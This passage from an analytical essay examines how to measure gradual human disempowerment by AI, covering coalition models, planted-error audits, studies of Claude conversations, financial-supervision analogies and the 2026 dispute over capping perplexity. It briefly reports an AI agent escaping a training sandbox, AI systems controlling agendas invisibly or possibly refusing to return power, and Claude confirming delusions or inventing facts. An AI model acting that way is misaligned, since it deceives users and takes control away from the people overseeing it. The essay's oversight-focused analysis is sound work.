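Cutting two seats is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement. Fewer people take part, and the coalitions become fewer and smaller. When AI systems are given seats, or AI enfranchisement, the number and size of the coalitions stay the same and only their composition changes. The percentages fall steadily as AI systems take more seats, but control shifts abruptly. With two AI members, one of the ten minimal coalitions is entirely human, so the three people can still outvote the AI systems. With three AI members, no all-human majority is possible, and one majority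 consists entirely of AI systems.

Those three systems might disagree, but if they are copies of one model and always vote alike, they decide every question and the two people cannot change the outcome. This is the end state in the RAND model, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A count of one does not by itself show that people have lost influence. A committee that requires unanimity also has just one minimal coalition, containing everybody, so an analyst has to read the three metrics together.

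The last row of the table is the most worrying, because nothing in it has changed. Suppose the committee receives 40 proposals, an AI system shortlists three, and all five members would have preferred one of the other 37. They vote freely and never learn what they missed. This mechanism is agenda control, which Boudreaux calls the subtlest of the three and "practically invisible" in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). An analyst could treat the shortlisting as a separate decision, in which the AI system is the only decisive coalition, but would first have to know that it takes place.

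A committee is an easy case because its voting rules are written down. Much influence has no such rules, and people can have formal authority but little real influence. A manager who is free to reject an AI system's recommendations but has followed every one for two years still formally counts as a decisive coalition of one human. Boudreaux therefore also suggests tracking changes in how often people override AI advice, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the system's authority is.

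Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to record the make-up of decisive coalitions over the years, and policymakers to consider a minimum human presence in fields such as defence and critical infrastructure. They also recommend testing whether an organisation could take decisions back from AI systems. Boudreaux says this might not be possible because the systems might not return the power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing widely embedded systems would be costly. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making. The coalition model is a framework for such audits, but its metrics still need data from real institutions.

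### An early dashboard

The website *Tracking AI Influence* is a small public dashboard on gradual disempowerment. It has three key indicators, a feed of recent news about AI in government, business and society, and links to further reading on the hypothesis.

Its introduction lists five human roles that AI systems are taking over: labour, creativity, governance, companionship and decision-making. Three indicators are too few to cover each role separately, let alone everything in the list by Kulveit and colleagues. News items fill some of the gaps, but the feed reflects what journalists found interesting that week, and readers cannot compare it with last year's. The site describes its metrics as signs of AI's influence over important functions of society, so readers have to infer how much influence people have lost.

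### Why adoption is a poor measure

That inference is often wrong. Programmers who use AI to write all of their code may have lost control of their work, or they may be building things they could not have built alone. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short post with a comment thread, raises this problem with many of the proposed metrics. A chart of the share of code that AI writes would look the same in both cases, and many readers would take a rise as good news. Boudreaux worries about the loss of agency but reports feeling more capable since starting to use AI, because it makes writing apps and simulations possible.

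A lost skill or a habit of following advice does not prove much about lost influence either. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sailors who have GPS and can no longer steer by the stars. They have lost a skill but not power over where they go. People also defer to doctors, often wisely. Sharma and colleagues focus on whether the person ends up with false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that go against what they care about.

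*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests supplementing the adoption figures by interviewing people who use AI in a particular job, or asking them whether they feel in control. Researchers could also test whether users can predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the picture they have in mind has power over the tool, while one who types prompts and picks the best result is closer to a curator.

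The post also mentions formal definitions of power as the ability to reach many different goals, but warns that these can mislead. For example, someone holding a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons would count as enormously powerful, even though they would have very little power in practice.

The most concrete suggestion is to test human overseers by sending them cases they ought to reject. Suppose officials in a benefits office approve decisions drafted by an AI system, and an auditor slips 50 wrong decisions into a batch of 5,000. If the officials catch only 12 of the 50, or 24 per cent, their approval is mostly a formality.

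Planted errors also solve a problem with the override rate, which can fall even when a reviewer is catching a larger share of mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and a reviewer overrides 80 of them. After an upgrade, it makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 and the reviewer overrides 9. The override rate has dropped from 8 per cent to 0.9 per cent, which looks like growing deference to the system, but the reviewer now catches 90 per cent of the mistakes instead of 80 per cent. Nobody knows the total number of mistakes in ordinary work, but auditors know how many errors they planted and can calculate the share the reviewer catches.

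A commenter on the post thinks the test would catch many failures of oversight, but notes that auditors tend to plant the kinds of error they already expect, and that the test would reveal little about the institution around the overseer. Staff there may recognise a problem and keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it and wait months for a response. One could add that the test works only where a right answer exists, so an auditor can plant an error in a benefit calculation but not in a decision about what a city should look like.

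### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The largest dataset on disempowerment in actual AI use comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The other two are from Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so one study of conversations with Claude mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers then looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message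 that Claude wrote.

| Form | Severe case | Rate of severe potential | Rate of conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

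Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations, according to Anthropic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe distortion of beliefs.

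These rates are rough. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Small error rates also matter more when the events being counted are rare. The headline rate implies about 1,140 severe cases of distorted belief in the sample, and if the model had wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, some 750 of them would be false. The signs of actual harm are probably undercounted, though, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to report it.

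To study trends, Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Users talked more about sensitive topics, which explains part of the increase, but the rate also rose within those topics. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started to send ratings. Better models may also have led fewer people to complain about basic errors, so that other kinds of conversation made up a larger share of the feedback.

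The ratings also give reason to doubt that self-reports would solve the problem. Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favorably than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but stayed high among those who had adopted false beliefs. Such users would presumably tell an interviewer that they felt well informed.

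A second study is more reassuring. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026, using data that Anthropic supplied. They rated each conversation on a five-level scale from AI acting alone to complete human control. In 72 per cent of conversations the human led and the AI assisted, while the two levels with little or no human involvement made up 18.2 per cent. Delegation was highest for chores such as making presentation slides, at 58.7 per cent. Users were also more careful when the stakes were higher, taking Claude's output without changes in 13 per cent of high-stakes tasks compared with 21 per cent of trivial ones.

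This supports the distinction between adoption and disempowerment, because people brought Claude a lot of consequential work and mostly stayed in charge of it. But the rating model's validation was limited. For each category, Shao and colleagues compared the model with human labels on ten conversations, found 56 per cent agreement, and adjusted the instructions until the model matched all ten. They do not report its accuracy on conversations they had not used for tuning. A user can also lead a conversation while choosing among options Claude supplied. RAND's coalition counts miss this kind of agenda control too.

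Both studies look at individuals in single conversations, whereas the hypothesis concerns whole societies over decades. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two scales: if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI has subtly displaced those people's values, a growing share of the economy's work will serve values that nobody holds. Neither study tests this. Shao and colleagues also had no data from Anthropic's agentic products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where AI does longer pieces of work by itself and people probably delegate the most.

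## Which parts of the financial arrangement carry over to human influence?

Financial stress indices depend on four conditions. Markets produce new data every day, designers can check an index against past crises, damage to the economy shows the level at which stress becomes serious, and the indicators seldom stay high unless something is wrong. The first condition holds partly for human influence, and the other three hardly hold. Central banks did not design their instruments to monitor human influence, so conclusions about it are inferences from finance unless a named source draws them.

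### Four conditions

| Condition | Financial stress | Human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Fast data | Yes: public prices, every day | In part: AI companies have fast records but control access to them |
| Past crises | A handful | None of this kind |
| An outcome that fixes the threshold | Industrial production or GDP | No agreed outcome |
| Indicators that rise only with stress | Mostly | Few: AI use also grows when people benefit |

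Slow data are the smallest problem, because a process that takes decades does not call for a decision within days. Official figures on wages or public trust arrive months late, but AI companies could supply faster figures of their own. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports one such internal figure, 3.1 workdays by AI agents for each human workday. OpenAI could update a ratio like this daily, and it measures delegation fairly directly. But nobody outside an AI company can calculate the ratio unless the company releases the data, whereas a supervisor can look up bond prices without a bank's permission.

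The lack of past crises to calibrate against matters more. The designers of the CISS had so few crises to work with that many different designs fitted them about equally well. With none, there would be no way to rule out any design by checking its fit. People have lost rights, property or political power before, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that those societies still relied on people. This left people with some influence, which eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. An analyst who calibrated an index on past dictatorships would be assuming a limit to the damage that might not exist once AI systems do the work.

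Economic growth can't show where to set the threshold either. The ECB's economists estimated the level at which financial stress becomes harmful by measuring its effect on industrial production. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario of "relative disempowerment", in which people keep their wealth and purchasing power while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. GDP would grow quickly and could mask the shift. An economist who applied the ECB's method to such a country would find production rising as human influence fell, and would conclude that no loss of influence was harmful. A better outcome to measure is whether people can take back control of a decision when they try. Organisations could test this in drills, although somebody would still have to decide how many failures are too many.

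Few indicators of human influence are as specific as a credit spread. Spreads and volatility can rise for harmless reasons, but they rarely stay high for years in a healthy market. AI use, by contrast, could rise for decades because people find it useful. The share of planted errors that human reviewers catch is a better indicator, because it is hard to think of a harmless reason for it to fall.

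### Three rising series

The CISS ranks each value against the series' own history, so the same method would misrepresent a steady loss of human influence.

Suppose an analyst tracks three indicators in two countries for ten years. Each indicator rises by 1 percentage point a year in country A and by 10 in country B.

| | Year 1, both countries | Year 10, country A | Year 10, country B |
|---|---|---|---|
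| Investment decisions that AI systems make alone | 2% | 11% | 92% |
| Benefit decisions that no official examines | 3% | 12% | 93% |
| News articles that no person edits | 4% | 13% | 94% |
| Index from ranks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average on a fixed scale from 0% to 100% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.93 |

Every value is a new record, so every rank is 1.0 from the first year onwards. The three series are always the same distance above the midpoint of the ranks, so the correlations between them are also 1. The CISS formula then gives 1² = 1 for both countries in every year. Even after a decade, the index would not show an official whether people had lost a tenth of their say in these decisions or nearly all of it.

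A small improvement would make the index misleading. Suppose that in year 11 the three indicators fall by 1.1 points in country A and by 11 points in country B. Each indicator is now below its values for years 9 and 10 but above its value for year 8, so its rank is 9/11, or 0.82, and the index drops to 0.67 in both countries. The problem appears to have shrunk by a third, but AI systems in country B still make 81 per cent of investment decisions alone.

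The St. Louis Fed dealt with trends in its index by switching from levels to changes, but that would not help here. Within each series, the nine annual changes are identical, so each gets the average rank of 5/9, and the index is 0.31 in both countries. Ranking changes would show whether the loss sped up, but would not distinguish a slow steady loss from a fast one.

Fixed reference levels avoid the problem, as the last row of the table shows. Percentages have natural limits at 0 and 100. For other series, somebody has to choose a reference level, and long stability is one possible guide. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at about 70 per cent. If 60 per cent counts as no loss and zero as total loss, a fall in labour's share to 45 per cent scores 0.25 and a fall to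 6 per cent scores 0.90, regardless of when it happens. Choosing 60 per cent is still a judgement, because a century at that level shows what is normal but not how large a share people need to keep their influence.

A fixed scale can also approach its limit too early. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes how this happened to MMLU, a knowledge test for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Around 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Similarly, the share of office workers who use AI could reach 95 per cent while people still direct the work, and it would then be useless for tracking later changes. A dashboard needs some indicators that approach their limit only when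 the loss of human influence is severe.

### Decline in several domains at once

The CISS gives extra weight to stress that appears in several markets at once. The same weighting makes sense for human influence if, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, losing influence in one domain makes people less able to correct problems in the others.

The principle carries over more easily than the formula. The CISS uses correlations to detect widespread stress, but any two series that rise steadily are almost perfectly correlated, even if they are unrelated. The averages that Aikman and colleagues compared for the Federal Reserve's heatmap do not rely on correlations. In the following example, 0 means no loss of influence over a domain and 1 means a total loss.

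| Loss in economy, culture, state | Average | Geometric mean | Domains above a fixed limit of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3 |

The ordinary average treats the two cases as equal. The geometric mean separates them, but it gives a perfect score to a country whose people have almost no influence over their economy. A count of domains above a limit shows how widely the loss has spread, but not how deep it is. It is probably safest to publish the count next to the three separate readings. The limit has to be a fixed level, because a steadily rising series is always above the 80th percentile of its own past.

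A supervisor could also measure the links between domains directly. In their survey of related methods, Chavleishvili and Kremer describe the "absorption ratio", which is the share of the variation in 51 US stock market sectors that is explained by the ten most important common factors. A high ratio is a sign of fragility, because shocks spread faster and further when markets are tightly linked. For human influence, the counterpart might be the number of institutions that depend on the same AI model. If a single model drafts benefit decisions, screens loan applications and summarises the news, a flaw in it affects all three at once. A supervisor could measure this dependence from purchasing records alone, without needing a past crisis for calibration.

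### Slow indicators first, a fast index for failed overrides

Supervisors usually track vulnerabilities with a dashboard and stress with an index. A gradual loss of human influence resembles a vulnerability much more than stress, so the main instrument should be a dashboard updated infrequently, perhaps once a year, with separate readings for each domain.

Some indicators of human influence should move before that influence is lost. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in the human skills for a task because they expect AI to take it over. This makes AI more likely to take it over. The number of people training as translators or junior lawyers could therefore fall years before anyone found that the work was impossible without AI. Enrolment also falls for other reasons, such as low pay or a shrinking population, so a drop would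 be a reason to investigate rather than a measure of lost influence.

A fast index makes sense for one kind of event, a failed attempt to stop, correct or reverse an AI system. Failed overrides are sudden, and investigators can establish fairly quickly what happened. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, mentions a related incident from September 2026, when an AI agent escaped a training sandbox (an environment meant to isolate it from the outside world) and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. A weekly index could combine the number of failed overrides with how long each system kept running and how many sectors it affected. Because the index would fall back after each incident, ranks might work here once several years of data existed.

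A calm reading can mean either that people still have influence or that they have stopped trying to use it. Suppose staff at an agency try to override their AI system 400 times in a year and fail 8 times, a failure rate of 2 per cent. Five years later they try only 10 times and never fail. The rate has fallen to zero, but perhaps only because most of the staff have stopped trying. Regular drills would solve this by requiring the agency to halt the system or reverse a decision a fixed number of times each month, so that the failure rate no longer depends on whether staff choose to challenge the system.

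### Human skills as a capital buffer

Warnings from even a good dashboard may come too late, so financial authorities make banks build up capital before trouble is visible. This protection does not rely on forecasting. The closest equivalent for human influence is a reserve of people who can still do the work, together with the legal and practical means to return that work to them.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend something close to this. Organisations would have to maintain human expertise, institutional knowledge and working procedures for deliberation so that they could take decisions back from AI systems.

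Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide 10,000 cases a week, and a trained caseworker can decide 50. Deciding every case by hand would take 200 caseworkers. If 3,000 of the cases are urgent because the applicants couldn't otherwise pay their rent, the agency needs 60 caseworkers to handle those cases in a week when it has to switch the system off. If it has kept only 20, it can handle a third of them. If training takes eighteen months, the agency has to start training caseworkers that long before it needs them, much as banks get up to a year to meet a higher buffer requirement.

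Competition discourages holding spare capital and spare staff, since both cost money in good years. A rule that applies to everybody would at least remove the disadvantage of holding reserves among competitors under the same authority. The positive neutral buffer is the most useful precedent, because it requires banks to hold some capital even when risks look normal. A similar rule for skills would let an authority ask for a minimum reserve now, without first having to show that people are losing influence.

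The analogy has some limits that affect how a reserve of human skill would have to work. People tend to lose skills they never use, whereas capital can sit untouched for ten years and still absorb a loss, so the agency's 60 caseworkers would need real cases every week. Drills take time but strengthen the reserve, unlike spending capital, which depletes it. Supervisors also have no unit for competence like the euro for capital. The closest measure would be a test result, such as the share of urgent cases the staff decide correctly during a week without AI.

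Releasing the reserve is harder too. A central bank can cut a buffer to zero in an afternoon, but caseworkers can take over only if somebody has the authority to switch the system off, and if the courts, landlords and banks that deal with the agency can still handle decisions that people make. One organisation's reserve may be useless if the institutions it deals with have been rebuilt to work only with automated systems, which is a reason to run some drills across several institutions at once.

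### The perplexity dispute

In November and December 2026, researchers at the largest American AI companies argued over whether a single number could serve as a limit for AI. Their dispute is about the models' capabilities, not human influence, but it shows what happens to a useful measure when somebody proposes to attach consequences to it.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, which it does in small pieces called tokens. Its logarithm is

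log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens in a text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives each correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a blind guess among four options. Lower values are better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which is a perplexity of roughly 2.7. OpenAI measured it on its own internal source code.

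Pachocki suggested that laboratories agree on common limits and not cross them until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, presented limits on superintelligence as a way to keep humanity in control of its future. Constantin reports that the company considers perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

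Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. These include that developers measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, so it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which rewards teach the model to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two of them.

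| Model | Pretraining loss (log-perplexity) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | — | 127 |
| o1 | Almost equal to GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly equal to GPT-4o's | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |

A limit between the last two models would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. The gap also persisted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's published curve shows little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that lawmakers were relying on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other ways of improving their models.

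Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier of such models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same were true of the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it is, especially if a cap left companies with no other way to improve.

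Kaplan's second objection is that companies could worsen their models' perplexity at almost no cost and without weakening the models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example. A model that never uses the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity is infinite, so it would comply with any cap while remaining extremely useful. Auditors would catch this trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and in some cases it may be unclear whether a change in training counts as cheating.

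The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour people don't intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A cap on perplexity would leave a loophole similar to the one left by limiting only bank loans. The Basel Committee avoided that loophole by choosing a broad measure of credit for its buffer guide.

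The two companies are closer than this list of faults suggests, because both would end up using several measures. Pachocki's proposal refers to "perplexity and other measurements" and, as Larsen and colleagues note, already lists progress outside pretraining among its weaknesses. Kaplan wants to add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think even a plain cap on perplexity would be worthwhile to gain time, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worry more that laboratories would keep discovering better training methods that the cap stopped them from using, then advance rapidly as soon as it was lifted.

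As in finance, people may game an indicator of human influence once it matters. Suppose a law required an official's signature on every benefit decision and counted each signature as human control. The agency could comply while its officials signed 300 decisions an hour. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face the same problem in defining which work at AI companies improves capabilities. They want a definition that still works if companies relabel what they do, and they would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that matters. On that principle, a decision would count as human only if the reviewer had enough time to reject it and regularly caught planted errors.

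Even a perfect measure of capability would not replace these checks. If every laboratory stopped developing new models today, hospitals, companies and ministries could still keep handing decisions to the existing models for another twenty years.

### Who would have to act?

Macroprudential supervision works as well as it does because somebody has a mandate to watch the system, the power to obtain data, and a duty to respond or explain. OpenAI's proposal has little of this so far. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if a company exceeded it.

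Companies have acted anyway. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. These delays are a disadvantage in a competitive industry. But Anthropic chose the measures and their length itself, which banks cannot do with their required capital buffers.

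Some proposals borrow more from financial supervision. In a 2023 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed "technoprudentialism", modelled on the macroprudential role of bodies such as the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Their proposal included a Geotechnology Stability Board. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow the development of the most advanced models if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint that would turn recent US state laws into a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology describes this as "reverse federalism" and names laws in California, New York and Illinois among the blueprint's models.

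OpenAI's plans mainly target the few companies that build the most capable models. Gradual disempowerment could happen in thousands of organisations that use those models, so a body that watched only the developers would see little of it. To monitor it, the body would need records of overrides, drill results and information about which institutions depend on which models. Existing agencies could do part of this work. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the American National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the share of people in decisive coalitions as a dimension of AI risk, alongside reliability and security. That would help standardise the measure, but a standards agency cannot make a ministry respond to it.

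Independence would be harder to secure than in finance. The ESRB assesses banks, funds and insurers, but a board for human influence would also have to assess governments, including the one that appoints its members and pays its staff. If a finance ministry had handed most of its budget planning to an AI system, it would have an interest in how the board counted that. National audit offices may be a better model than central banks because they examine the governments that fund them.

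The duty to respond could follow the ESRB's rule of "act or explain". A fixed trigger for policy would be premature because there are no data for estimating the right level, but a fixed trigger for an explanation is much safer. For example, whenever reviewers at an agency catch fewer than half of the planted errors, its head could have 90 days to publish either a remedy or a reason for not having one. If the limit is too strict, the only harm from a false alarm is an unnecessary report.

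### Diffuse responsibility

One objection to dashboards is that they let every official avoid responsibility. With thirty indicators, each official can find one that looks fine and assume that the bad ones are someone else's job. There is some support for this in finance, where hardly any European authority took new measures in 2019 against the visible risks in commercial property.

A single number would not necessarily have done better. OpenAI's proposal has a clear main yardstick but names nobody who must act on it. In March 2020, the original St. Louis index would have given an official a reason to do nothing. Somebody becomes responsible when a rule assigns an indicator to a particular office. Each indicator on a dashboard of human influence should therefore have a named office, a level at which that office must respond, and a deadline.

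This answers only part of the objection, because officials can learn to write uninformative explanations. But the rule leaves a public record of who knew what and when, which parliaments and journalists can use.

### Watchers who depend on AI

The people who run the dashboard may rely on AI systems to do so. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI labour will probably be too fast, too extensive and too complex for people to oversee closely. The largest studies of how people delegate to Claude already relied on AI models to classify the conversations. If the monitoring model misses the same problems as the systems it monitors, its readings will look normal when they should not.

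Auditors can cope with the speed and volume of decisions by sampling them. If they check 400 randomly chosen decisions by hand, they can estimate the error rate to within about 5 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. This holds whether the agency made ten thousand decisions or ten million, so a small team can independently check a very large system. Using models from different suppliers would also reduce the risk of shared blind spots, but less reliably than human checks, because the suppliers may train on much of the same text.

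Complexity is harder to deal with. A caseworker can tell whether a housing benefit is correct, but perhaps nobody can judge a supply plan that an AI system has optimised across 40 countries. Random samples don't help if the auditors cannot recognise a mistake. Constantin reports that OpenAI would tie its first capability threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki, quoted by The Next Web, believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. For human influence, one cautious approach is to publish the share of decisions that no person can evaluate as a separate indicator, without assuming that those decisions are good or bad.

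The monitoring body should also measure its own dependence on AI. Once a year, its staff could compile part of the dashboard without AI, compare the result with the automated version, and publish the differences. If they could no longer compile it themselves, they should report that on the dashboard too.
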